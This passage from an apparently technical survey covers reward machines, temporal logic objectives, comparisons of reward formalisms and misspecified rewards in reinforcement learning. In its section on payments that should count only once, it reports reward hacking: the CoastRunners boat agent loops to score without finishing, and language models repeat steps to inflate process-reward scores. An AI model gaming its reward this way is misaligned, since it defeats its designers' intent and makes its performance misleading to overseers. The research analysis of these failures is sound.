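In the main experiment, the agent saw a number N from 1 to 10, then had to visit B and C once each and D exactly N times. The agent using the new machine learned the task for every N. Counting automata failed when N was above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues had built them to recognize numbers up to 3. The experiment therefore shows that variables save the designer from listing every value, but it doesn't show that counters can't handle larger values. For N up to 3, the counting agent that learned from all counter values was faster.

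The experiments also confirm that the agent needs to see the machine's state. An earlier version of the method used the same kind of monitor but hid its state from the agent, which did not learn the task reliably even with N fixed at 1.

Donnelly and colleagues overstate the weakness of counters in one respect. In their example, the agent sees A some number of times, then B, and must then go to C if it saw A fewer than M times and to D otherwise. They argue that a counting automaton needs about M branches for this because it can only test for zero, but one counter is enough. The automaton adds M − 1 at the first A, subtracts 1 at each later A until the counter reaches zero, and checks at B whether anything is left. An ordinary reward machine does need about M states.

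The table compares the machines. Its last column gives the number of memory values the agent may have to distinguish in an episode of n steps.

| Type of memory | Patterns it can recognize | Memory values in n steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finite states only | Regular | A fixed number |
| Stack, all visible | Deterministic context-free | Up to exponential in n |
| Stack, top k visible | Deterministic context-free, but the best policy may be out of reach | A fixed number, up to exponential in k |
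| One counter | Regular and some context-free | Proportional to n |
| Two or more counters | Anything a program can recognize | A power of n for simple counts, exponential for retracing |
| Stored variables | Regular and some others; exact class unknown | Depends on the task, possibly infinite |

All of these machines assign rewards to individual histories, so none can express a task that is nonlinear in the probabilities of histories, such as sending carts in two wings by different routes.

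### Noisy rewards

Gaon and Brafman's agent had to discover the automaton behind its rewards, and other researchers have developed similar methods for reward machines. These methods fail if the rewards are noisy. When the same sequence of labels earns a reward of 0.95 one time and 1.1 another, no ordinary reward machine fits both. Even if no sequence repeats, the learner keeps adding machine states to explain random differences.

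In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) extend their 2022 work on reward machines that output a probability distribution instead of a number. Their algorithm looks for the smallest machine whose average rewards all lie within a known distance ε of the observed rewards. When a new observation contradicts the current machine, the algorithm first tries to adjust the averages and changes the structure only if that fails.

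In one test, the agent had to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and sell it at a fluctuating price. The new method learned an optimal policy, while a method designed for noise-free rewards ran out of time trying ever larger reward machines. A third method, which repeats each surprising sequence and averages the results, was slower. It got stuck in a farming task because the agent could rarely reproduce the same sequence. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

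The new method requires a known ε and noise small enough not to hide a difference between two averages. It does not make any new task expressible, because the value of a policy depends only on expected rewards. Replacing each reward distribution with its average therefore gives an ordinary reward machine with the same policy values. The distributions matter only while the agent is learning the machine.

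### Conditions on numbers and objects

Two proposals from 2026 remove the hand-written labelling function. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces labels with conditions on the environment's state, such as "x is at least 5 and less than 6". When the designer supplies the machine, learning proceeds exactly as it does with an ordinary reward machine that has matching labels, and the two gave identical results in the experiments.

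Their agent can also infer the machine, including the numbers in the conditions, if the designer specifies what form the conditions take. In a grid with finitely many cells, it learned an optimal policy. In continuous environments, its policies were good but not optimal. Agents given the correct machine also fell short of optimal, so the neural networks that estimated values were at least partly responsible. The learned conditions were very accurate. In one continuous task, the learned boundaries of a room were off by at most about 0.002.

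*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) allows conditions that combine different kinds of data. For example, a warehouse robot might have to be within a certain distance of a shelf while holding an item that has a given identification number and weighs less than 10 kilograms. The designer writes this as a logical formula, and a general-purpose solver serves as the labelling function by checking at each step which conditions are true.

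The full logic can also compare a quantity's value now with its value at the next step, which makes some questions about formulas undecidable. Olivieri and colleagues leave out such comparisons. The remaining logic still translates into a finite automaton, so its memory of past steps stays regular even though the conditions on each step are much richer. The same is true of Krug and Neider's machines.

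The agent rarely receives rewards of this kind, because it gets nothing until it satisfies the whole formula. Olivieri and colleagues therefore combined learning from every machine state with *hindsight experience replay*, which treats a state the agent happened to reach as if it had been the goal. In tests on a simulated car in a parking lot, only the combination learned a successful policy on the hardest of four tasks.

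### Machines written by language models

Language models can write a reward machine from a description in plain English. In 2023, Bester and colleagues had ChatGPT write one for the simple task of collecting exactly one item of mail and delivering it without breaking a decoration. Someone still had to write the code that detected the mail and the decorations.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) automates that part too. A language model reads the task description, chooses the labels and writes the reward machine. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then decides which labels apply to each image from the environment. Because the reward machine keeps track of the past, the vision-language model can judge each image separately.

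A single wrong label from the vision model can put an ordinary reward machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode, so the method keeps a probability for each machine state. Suppose the robot is at the coffee machine in 10 percent of images, and the vision model reports coffee in 90 percent of those and in 10 percent of the others. A report of coffee is as likely to be false as true, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. After one such report, u₀ and u₁ each have probability 0.5. If it is then certain that the robot has entered the office, the robot receives a reward of 0.5, which is the increase in the expected total reward so far.

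The language model can also build physical facts into the machine. For example, if the machine encodes that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report that the drawer is open does not complete the task too early.

Parac and colleagues tested the method on grid navigation, robotic manipulation and collecting objects in a three-dimensional world. In all three, it succeeded more often than earlier methods that use vision-language models to provide rewards. The method still needs some help from people, because it estimates how often the vision model is wrong by comparing the model's labels with correct ones on a sample of trajectories. The probabilities also protect only against mislabeled images. If the language model has misunderstood the task and written the wrong machine, the agent will carry out the wrong task even with perfect labels.

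## Temporal logic, average reward and a comparison of formalisms

A reward machine can keep track of the past, but it still adds up discounted rewards, so events in the distant future have almost no effect on the total. Some rules apply equally at all times. A cart that rolls down the stairs on step 1,000 breaks the rule "never roll down the stairs" just as badly as one that does so on step 1. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL), a language that engineers also use to specify how programs should behave, expresses such rules directly.

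A formula combines labels that are true or false at each step, such as "ward" or "stairs", using "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to time.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| always not stairs | The cart never rolls down the stairs |
| eventually ward | The cart reaches the ward at some point |
| (not ward) until clean | The cart becomes clean at some point and stays out of the ward before then |
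| always eventually ward | The cart visits the ward infinitely often |
| eventually always parked | From some point on, the cart stays parked |

The only basic time operators are "next", which refers to the following step, and "until". "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" means "not p" never happens. The agent tries to maximize the probability that the formula holds over an infinite run.

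### A probability that jumps

Suppose a cart stands at the top of a staircase. At each time step it rolls down with probability α and otherwise stays where it is. Once at the bottom, it remains there. If α is 0, the formula "always not stairs" holds with probability 1. If α is above 0, the probability that the cart is still at the top after n time steps is (1 − α)ⁿ. This shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the formula holds with probability 0 however small α is. The table compares these probabilities with a discounted reward of 1 for each time step that the cart starts at the top, at γ = 0.9.

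| α | Probability that the formula holds | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 9.91 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 9.17 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Subramani and colleagues use an environment like this one to prove that neither a Markov reward nor a reward machine can reproduce the formula's ranking, in which the first cart is best and all the others tie. Take any reward between 0 and 1, even one that depends on the whole history. Compared with a cart that never rolls, the reward at step t can differ only if the cart has rolled by then, which has probability at most (t + 1)α. The two values therefore differ by at most

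Σₜ γᵗ (t + 1)α = α/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.9 this is 100α, which goes to 0 as α does. So if all the carts with α above 0 have the same value, the cart with α = 0 must have that value too.

This failure is mild, because the reward in the table still gives the top rank to the cart that never rolls and differs from the formula only in how it ranks carts that all end up at the bottom. A hospital would probably prefer a cart that lasts 1,000 steps on average to one that lasts ten, so the discounted ranking is arguably better.

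### Translating formulas when the probabilities are unknown

The jump matters more if the designer does not know the transition probabilities. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies how to translate formulas into rewards in that case. It calls a translation *optimality preserving* if every policy optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. The reward does not have to rank the other policies correctly.

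Even "eventually ward" has no such translation into discounted rewards. Suppose the cart can take a shortcut, which gets it to the ward at once with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. It can also wait for a lift, which comes at each step with probability q. If q is above 0, the lift eventually comes, so waiting is the right choice. With a reward of 1 for arriving, the shortcut is worth 0.95 and waiting is worth γq/(1 − γ(1 − q)). At q = 0.1, waiting is worth 0.47 if γ is 0.9 and 0.99 if γ is 0.999, so a designer who knows q can choose a high enough γ. But if q is 0.001, waiting is worth only 0.50 even at γ = 0.999.

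Other rewards cannot solve this problem. A reward that works for all probabilities must work when the lift is broken and the shortcut never fails, so in that case it must value the shortcut above waiting by some margin. Because of discounting, waiting for a lift that almost never comes is worth nearly the same as waiting for a broken one. The reward therefore still favors the shortcut when the lift almost never comes and the shortcut very rarely fails, even though waiting is then the right choice. Alur and colleagues note that their proof does not require the reward machine to be finite, so it covers every reward that depends on history.

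They also describe earlier translations that work if the discount is close enough to 1. One combines the environment with an automaton for the formula and gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ in the automaton's accepting states and no reward elsewhere. The discount is γ₁ in the accepting states and a larger γ₂ elsewhere. How close the discounts must be to 1 depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer who does not know these cannot be sure that the chosen discounts are close enough.

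The difficulty disappears if every run ends. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) recall in *DeepDFA* that any formula about finite runs can be translated into an ordinary finite automaton. If the agent then receives a reward of 1 at the end of each run the automaton accepts, and 0 otherwise, its expected undiscounted return equals the probability that the formula holds. The automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length in the worst case, but it is often small in practice.

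### Averaging instead of discounting

Another solution is to replace the discounted sum with the *limit-average reward*, the average reward per step over an ever longer period:

lim (1/T) E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}] as T goes to infinity.

If the average does not converge, the definition uses the lowest level it keeps returning to. In the staircase example, the same reward of 1 per step at the top gives a long-run average of 1 if α = 0 and 0 otherwise, exactly matching the formula.

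Alur and colleagues prove that this works for all formulas of the forms "eventually p" and "always p". For "eventually p", a reward machine gives a reward of 0 until p happens and 1 at every step from then on. For "always p", it gives 1 at every step until p fails and 0 afterwards. The average reward of each run is then 1 if the formula holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected average is the probability that the formula holds. The same machine works in every environment because its rewards depend only on the labels.

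No machine that reads only labels can do this for "always eventually ward". Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 per visit. One plan visits the ward at every step but has a 10 percent chance of breaking down at the start, so its expected average reward is 0.9. Another visits the ward every hundredth step without fail and averages 0.01. The second plan is better under the formula because it satisfies it with probability 1 instead of 0.9. Every such machine fails in a similar way in some environment, because it must give a higher average reward for constant visits than for none, and visits can be so rare that their average reward is close to that of no visits.

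This left open whether a machine designed for one environment could succeed. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that it can. The designer has to know the environment's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities. The machine reads the environment's actual transitions as well as their labels, so this result does not contradict the earlier one. The proof also covers *ω-regular* objectives, a wider class that includes every pattern a finite automaton can recognize based on which states it visits infinitely often.

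A simple example shows the main difficulty. At the store, the cart can either wait or go to the ward, from which it always returns. The task is to visit the ward infinitely often. The cart can do this without leaving these two places, but if every step spent in them earned a reward of 1, a cart that waited at the store forever would also average 1. Le and colleagues avoid this by selecting regions with a single prescribed action in each state, here going to the ward and coming back. They design the machine so that a run averages 1 only if it eventually stays in such a region and follows the prescribed actions. A cart that visits the ward every hundredth step satisfies the formula but averages less. This is acceptable because the translation only has to ensure that the policies with the highest average satisfy the formula with the highest possible probability.

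They also prove that the machine needs memory, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, a successful car drives on forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for driving on. A car that never visits the station has the same average, so no Markov reward can give the successful car a higher average. A machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step in the one-visit state.

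### What a learner can guarantee

A task can be hard to learn even when its translation is exact. Suppose the cart must choose between two parking spots above the stairs. One is perfectly safe, and in the other the cart has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping at each step. The rule "always not stairs" holds with probability 1 in the safe spot and 0 in the other. If a learner watches each spot for 100,000 steps, there is about a 90 percent chance that it sees no slip and cannot tell the spots apart. With a discounted reward of 1 per safe step and γ = 0.99, choosing the wrong spot would lower the expected return by only about 0.01 out of a possible 100.

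Learning theorists often seek algorithms with a *PAC-MDP* guarantee (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). With high probability, such an algorithm outputs a clearly suboptimal policy only a limited number of times. The limit depends on the numbers of states and actions, the size of the task description, and the desired accuracy and confidence, but not on the transition probabilities. Efficient algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards. Alur and colleagues prove that none exists for "always" formulas, because the chance of a slip can be arbitrarily small. They report that Yang, Littman and Carbin, working concurrently, proved the same for every formula that is not *finitary*. A formula is finitary if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether it holds. Guarantees are possible if the learner already knows enough about the transition probabilities,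 such as a lower bound on the nonzero ones.

Without such knowledge, a weaker guarantee is still possible. Le and colleagues give an algorithm that approximately solves a sequence of discounted problems, and prove that it converges to an optimal policy for average reward in any finite environment. An agent can therefore use their translation and this algorithm to learn any LTL or ω-regular objective in the limit, although there can be no general bound on how long that takes.

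A formula can also give an agent too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must pass through a middle region to reach a goal, when part of that region is a trap it cannot leave. The paper's method uses failed runs to narrow the region until it excludes the trap. Any run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one.

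### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, which they call formalisms. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of the stationary policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 17 × 17 = 289 ordered pairs and showed the results in a diagram.

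The table covers six of the formalisms that people use or could use in practice, and omits theoretical ones such as an arbitrary ranking of policies. A *regularized* reward adds a bonus or penalty at each step that depends on the action probabilities in the current state, often to encourage random behavior. A nonlinear function of the expected return can express goals such as "achieve an expected return of at least 5".

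| Formalism | A ranking it cannot produce | Formalisms that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Separate routes above shared routes | Reward machine, temporal logic, function of expected return |
| Reward machine | The cart that never rolls first, all others tied | Temporal logic, average reward |
| Temporal logic | Three deterministic policies at three levels, without chance events | Markov reward, average reward |
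| Average reward | One route above another when both end in the same parking bay | Markov reward, temporal logic |
| Regularized reward | Separate routes above shared routes | Reward machine, temporal logic, function of expected return |
| Function of expected return | Policies that sometimes use each of three actions above all others | Temporal logic |

Temporal logic cannot rank deterministic policies in three levels when there are no chance events, because each policy then has only one possible run, and a formula is either true or false of that run. So a temporal formula cannot express the hospital's original four-level ranking of the cart's policies, which a Markov reward can express easily. Average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often, so the cart's route to the bay makes no difference.

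A function of the expected return can express the separate-routes rule. If the lift has a reward of 1 on the way out and −1 on the way back, and the ramp has the opposite, the two acceptable policies have expected returns of 10 and −10, and the forbidden ones have 0.53 and −0.53. The absolute value of the expected return therefore ranks the acceptable policies above the forbidden ones. A regularized reward cannot express the rule because its bonus depends on one state at a time, so the earlier proof for Markov rewards still applies.

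The last row of the table concerns an agent with one state and three actions. The formula "eventually a and eventually b and eventually c" holds with probability 1 if the agent gives each action positive probability, and with probability 0 otherwise. An even mixture of the actions with the lowest and highest rewards has the same expected return as some mixture of all three. Any function of the expected return therefore gives the two mixtures the same score, although only the mixture of all three satisfies the formula.

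Reward machines, regularized rewards and functions of the expected return can each express everything that Markov rewards can. These are the only cases in which one of the six formalisms can express everything that another can. For example, a regularized reward can rank two deterministic policies equally and above every mixture of them. A function of the expected return can require that the agent take a route with probability at least one half, without favoring higher probabilities. Reward machines, temporal logic and average reward can do neither, because each assigns a score to every run and averages these scores.

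### Formalisms that turn out to be equivalent

The diagram also contains three groups of equivalent formalisms. The first contains the expected value of any function of one return, of several returns, or of the whole trajectory. These are equally expressive because a return can encode an entire trajectory. For example, the cart's four moves can be numbered from 0 to 3, with these numbers as rewards and γ set to 0.1. If lift out is 0 and ramp back is 3, repeating this round trip returns 0.303030…, and every other sequence of moves has its own decimal expansion. The digits determine the sequence, so a function of the return can assign each sequence any score.

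The second group contains functions of several expected returns, functions of the occupancy measure, and functions of the probability distribution over trajectories. If each reward is 1 for a single type of transition and 0 for all others, the list of expected returns is the occupancy measure. For stationary policies, the occupancy measure determines the probability of every trajectory. Objectives that are concave in the occupancy measure are a special case.

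The third group replaces these functions with arbitrary rankings of the same three things, which adds tasks such as lexicographic priority. Some lexicographic rankings cannot be expressed as a single score of any kind. If hygiene takes priority over speed, hygiene can take every value from 0 to 1, and speed can vary at each of those values, then each level of hygiene needs its own interval of scores, and the intervals cannot overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, but there are more levels of hygiene than fractions, so no such score exists. However, a score assigned directly to policies can distinguish policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches, which the third group cannot do.

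### How much the comparison settles

The equivalences depend on permissive definitions. A computer's standard number format stores about 16 digits, so the decimal code above would stop tracking the cart accurately after about 16 trips, and the function that decodes it would be far too irregular to optimize. The second equivalence needs one reward function for each possible transition, which is 11 × 4 × 11 = 484 for the small grid with the fire. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest repeating the comparison with limited precision, continuous functions and a limit on the number of rewards.

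They also compare only stationary policies. Their negative results extend to policies with memory, since two formalisms that differ on stationary policies also differ on the larger set, but some positive results do not. For example, functions of the occupancy measure can express everything that reward machines can among stationary policies, but not once policies can have memory. Suppose one cart flips a coin at the store to choose between two routes and always returns by the other route, while a second cart flips a coin at both ends. The two have the same occupancy measure, so no function of it can distinguish them, but a reward machine that gives reward for each return by the other route can.

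This comparison is also strict, because a formalism fails if it cannot express a single total ranking in a single environment. Some of the tasks that separate the formalisms depend on ties that few designers would insist on. If the hospital requires only that a cart that never rolls rank above every cart that sometimes does, an ordinary Markov reward is enough.

Subramani and colleagues ask whether it is worth going beyond the expected value of a function of the trajectory. When only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking of their probability distributions that such an expected value cannot express violates independence or continuity, two of the axioms behind expected utility. But limits on average cost, which are common in engineering, violate both, so a violation does not show that a task is unreasonable.

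The order of this comparison is not a reliable guide to how hard each objective is to optimize. No function of the trajectory can express a limit on average cost, but a linear program can solve problems with such a limit. Optimizing the entropy of a single run's visits is NP-hard, even though that entropy is a function of the trajectory.

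## Inexpressible tasks as a source of misspecified reward

A reward is *misspecified* if maximizing it does not produce what the designer wants. Usually the designer has overlooked something, and a better Markov reward would have avoided the problem. But if no Markov reward expresses the task, every one the designer could choose gets some part of the task wrong. More thought or data about what people want can help correct an oversight, but an inexpressible task requires a richer state or a different kind of objective.

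### A good optimum with a bad ranking

The separate-routes rule, which requires clean and used linen to take different routes, illustrates the second error. No Markov reward expresses this rule, so the hospital might pick one acceptable policy and use reward B, which gives 1 for each action that policy prescribes. Reward B gives the following values at γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|
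| Lift out, ramp back | Yes | 10 |
| Lift both ways | No | 5.26 |
| Ramp both ways | No | 4.74 |
| Ramp out, lift back | Yes | 0 |

The right policy ranks first under this reward, but the order of the policies below it matters when the cart cannot follow the best one. Suppose repairs close the ramp to carts returning from the ward, so they must come back by the lift. The hospital would then want the cart to go out by the ramp. Under this reward, that policy has a value of 0, while the forbidden policy of taking the lift both ways has a value of 5.26.

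Training can run into the same problem. A cart that starts by taking the ramp out and the lift back obeys the rule. If it changes one leg to earn more reward, it breaks the rule until it changes the other leg too.

No other Markov reward ranks the policies better. Under the rule, each of the two acceptable policies must have a higher value than each of the two forbidden ones, which makes four comparisons. A Markov reward can satisfy at most two of the four, because switching the route on one leg changes the value by the same amount whichever route the cart takes on the other leg.

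The cart rarely breaks the rule when its policy is close to optimal. Suppose it picks its route at random at each end, with a strong preference for the rewarded one. If the policy's value is 1 percent below the maximum, at most about 2.1 percent of the cart's round trips break the rule. If the value is 47 percent below the maximum, the cart may break the rule on every trip.

### Fitting step scores to judgments of whole runs

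Many designers do not write a reward by hand. They show people pairs of short recordings of an agent, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), most of this work assumes that the answers come from a hidden Markov reward. The standard version uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It adds up the scores of the steps in each run to get totals G₁ and G₂, and predicts that a person prefers the first run with probability

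exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)).

Training adjusts the step scores to make the observed answers as likely as possible. Skalse and Abate point out that a model trained this way is misspecified whenever no Markov reward can express the underlying preferences.

Suppose people compare single round trips of the cart and always prefer a trip that keeps the linen apart. If all four comparisons appear equally often, the best-fitting reward scores the lift and the ramp equally at each end. It therefore gives each trip in a comparison a 50 percent chance of being preferred, however many consistent answers are collected.

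Unbalanced data can be more misleading. Suppose that lift out and ramp back is the preferred trip in three quarters of the comparisons, and that it is compared equally often with each of the two forbidden trips. The best fit then scores the lift 1.10 above the ramp on the way out, and the ramp 1.10 above the lift on the way back. This model predicts 75 percent of the answers correctly, so a developer could easily mistake the other 25 percent for noise. But it ranks the four policies almost exactly as the table above does, with ramp out and lift back last, although nobody judged that trip worse than another.

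*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley et al., 2022) mentions several reasons people's judgments may depend on history. People may have preferences about the order of events, earlier events may affect their mood, and they may have biases such as the peak-end rule, by which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its ending. Suppose one run has step scores of 1, 1, 1 and 4, and another has four scores of 2. The second has the higher total, but a viewer who follows the peak-end rule prefers the first. A history-dependent model can learn to reproduce that mistake, so fitting such judgments more closely can make the reward worse.

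### Markov and history-dependent reward models compared

Early and colleagues tested reward models on five tasks that depend on history. In one, an agent moves around a plane and earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key from another zone. The state contains only the agent's position. A program labeled each run with its true total reward, and the models had to infer the reward for each step from these totals. The mean squared error in predicting the total was 7.76 for a Markov model and 0.39 for the best overall model with an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory from step to step.

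Noise in the labels did much less harm than leaving memory out of the reward model. On nearly every measure in the noise tests, at least 30 percent of the labels had to be swapped before the best LSTM model was as inaccurate as the Markov model with perfect labels. Agents trained on the true reward also did poorly when they couldn't see the memory. However, Early and colleagues built these tasks to depend on history, so the results show how much harm ignoring history can do, but not how often real judgments depend on it.

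In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used human judgments, which they supplied themselves. Their model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It scores each step in light of everything before it and learns how much weight to give each step in the total. They collected 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task, used the learned reward to label a fixed set of recorded behavior, and trained an agent on the labeled data.

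In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with labels from up to 100 people. They compared a Markov model with *PrefMMT* (2024), a later transformer that processes states and actions separately before combining them. They also tested their own extension of *PrefMMT*, which mixes four such scoring modules to accommodate people who judge by different criteria. The table shows the trained agents' average scores. The two studies used different sets of tasks and labels, so scores should be compared only within a row.

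| Study | Tasks | Markov model | Single transformer | Mixture of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mazes | 20.2 | 49.4 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 83.7 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Handling objects | 72.8 | 74.7 | – |
| Yuan and colleagues | Mazes | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Walking, running and hopping | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Handling objects | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

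Inexpressibility explains at most part of these large gains. The maze and locomotion benchmarks score agents with Markov rewards, so a suitable Markov reward exists for each task. In Kim and colleagues' mazes, agents trained directly on the benchmark's reward scored 58.8, higher than agents trained on any learned reward. Yuan and colleagues say the mazes expose a structural limitation of Markov reward models. This limitation may apply to people's judgments about short recordings, but it doesn't apply to the task of reaching the goal.

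Other results suggest that the type of network matters. Kim and colleagues' LSTM model could also use history, but it scored only 24.3 in the mazes, and it scored 68.7 at handling objects, which was below the Markov model. The transformer also did well when a program generated the labels from a Markov reward. Kim and colleagues suspect that the transformer uses history to produce a reward that guides learning better.

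Part of the difference comes from noisy labels. On Yuan and colleagues' locomotion tasks, a Markov model that filters out suspicious labels scored 67.3, closing about 40 percent of the gap to the single transformer. When the researchers reversed another 30 percent of the labels, the filtered Markov model scored 59.8 and the transformer 57.0. The plain Markov model also slightly outperformed both transformers at closing a window, a routine movement on which people hardly disagreed.

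*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that rewards from Kim and colleagues' transformer worked worse than Markov rewards. For a hopping robot, the Markov reward tracked jumps, landings and falls, while the transformer's reward rose and fell every 200 steps regardless of these events. The transformer also scored runs poorly when they were longer than those it had trained on.

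A Markov reward may exist even for a double backflip, which seems the clearest case for history because the reward model has to track how far the robot has rotated. Kim and colleagues taught a simulated hopping robot to do one with 300 comparisons, while a Markov reward model failed. If the resulting policy uses only the current state, as the agents in their main experiments do, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. The Markov model's failure would then show only that such a reward is hard to find from comparisons.

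*RLAF* (2025) replaces the human judges with a finite automaton and proves that the learned policy is within ε of optimal for a history-dependent objective. The proof assumes that the reward model can express the objective, which a Markov reward model may be unable to do.

### Rules that refer to the previous subtask

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, separate the two errors more directly. They study agents that choose a subtask, such as "pick up an egg", and then choose the individual movements that complete it. An ordinary, or *flat*, reward depends on the state and the movement. They replace it with two rewards:

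- a high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) for starting subtask o in state s after subtask o⁻;
- a low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) for making movement a during subtask o.

They prove that this pair can express some instructions that a flat reward cannot. It can do so because it adds memory, with o⁻ recording what the agent did last and o recording what it is trying to do now. Adding both to the state would also make these rewards Markov.

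In the experiments, the language model GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards of each kind for each environment from English instructions. The table shows how often the resulting agents perfectly followed the instruction about subtasks, counting only rewards under which the agent still completed its main task.

| Instruction | Can a flat reward state it? | No added reward | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
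|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver all supplies of one type before switching | No | 20% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Alternate between apples and eggs | No | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Chop the ingredients in a given order | Yes | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

The first two instructions resemble the separate-routes rule, because the right choice depends on the previous one. GPT-4o's flat rewards for them often used nonexistent variables for the type of the previous delivery, or used the agent's current location as a stand-in for that type. A correct flat reward exists for the third instruction, but only one candidate was correct, because the code had to infer from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping. On a scale from 1 to 5, human viewers rated obedience to the chopping order at 1.70 with flat rewards and 4.47 with two-level ones.

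The gap is therefore as wide when a flat reward can express the instruction as when it can't, so much of the benefit of two-level rewards comes from making the right reward easier to write. The comparison also somewhat favors two-level rewards, because their prompts listed each level's instructions separately, while the flat prompts combined them. A more capable language model would probably write the chopping reward correctly.

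For the apples and eggs, even a perfect programmer would have to settle for a convention about which item comes first. The state includes every item's location, so if there are equally many of each, a flat reward could reward delivering an apple whenever the sink holds equal numbers and an egg otherwise. This produces alternating deliveries, but it penalizes an agent that starts with an egg, although the instruction allows that.

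### Payments that should count only once

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a well-known failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers trained an agent on the game, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could score highly without finishing. DeepMind (2020) describes the agent as going in circles and hitting the same blocks over and over.

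Rewarding each target only once requires memory, unless the state records which targets the boat has already hit. But the intended task was to finish quickly, and a Markov reward of −1 per step until the finish line expresses that. The targets were only meant to guide the agent. DeepMind attributes the failure to shaping rewards that were not potential-based. Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the boat had earned points for progress along the course and lost them for going back, it would have gained nothing by going in a full circle. The cause was careless design, since a suitable Markov reward was available.

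Developers have made the same mistake with language models. They sometimes train them with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a written solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that a model can get a very high total score by repeating unnecessary steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a model that learned to write more "thinking" steps because those earned the highest scores. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the reward includes a penalty of 0.3 for going in circles without reaching the right answer.

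Inexpressibility cannot be the cause here. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so a reward that ignores repeated steps is Markov. One of the remedies in the 2024 paper uses the difference between the scores of neighboring steps as the reward. Ten steps that each score 0.6 would add up to 6 in a plain sum, but with differences the total stays at 0.6 however many steps follow.

*Stop Summation* proposes judging a solution by the score of its weakest step instead of the sum of its step scores. Without discounting, this lowest score can still be written as a sum of Markov rewards if the reward for each step is the change in the lowest score so far. For scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.9, −0.5 and 0, which add up to the minimum, 0.4.

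### How much an approximation loses

Skalse and Abate ask whether one can bound the worst-case *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable result, when a Markov reward approximates a task with several objectives. If the task scores policies by their occupancy measures and training always finds a policy that is optimal for the reward, the smallest regret a designer can guarantee is the gap in score between the best policy and the best deterministic policy. Every Markov reward has an optimal deterministic policy, which training might find, so no reward can guarantee a better result than the best deterministic policy. Rewarding that policy's actions achieves exactly this result.

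The gap is zero for the separate-routes rule, but for other tasks it can be the whole value. When the hospital ranks policies by the ward that gets less service, an even split between two wards is worth 5 at γ = 0.9, while both deterministic policies are worth 0. Under the limit on average cost, the best policy earns an average of 0.3, while the only deterministic policy within the limit earns nothing. So no useful bound on the gap covers all such tasks.

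A designer who fits a reward to data faces a further loss. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) studies a learner that must choose a policy from a fixed set of data when its class of rewards does not contain the true one. For every learner, some true reward forces a regret of order

√(Cε) + R_max √(C log|F| / N).

Here ε is the average squared error of the closest reward in the class, C reflects how poorly the data may cover the relevant behavior, R_max is the size of the largest reward, |F| is the number of rewards in the class and N is the amount of data. More data shrinks the second term but not the first, and halving the first requires cutting ε to a quarter. The result applies to reward classes in general, not just Markov rewards. It assumes a true reward exists, so it does not cover the two-ward task or the limit on average cost.

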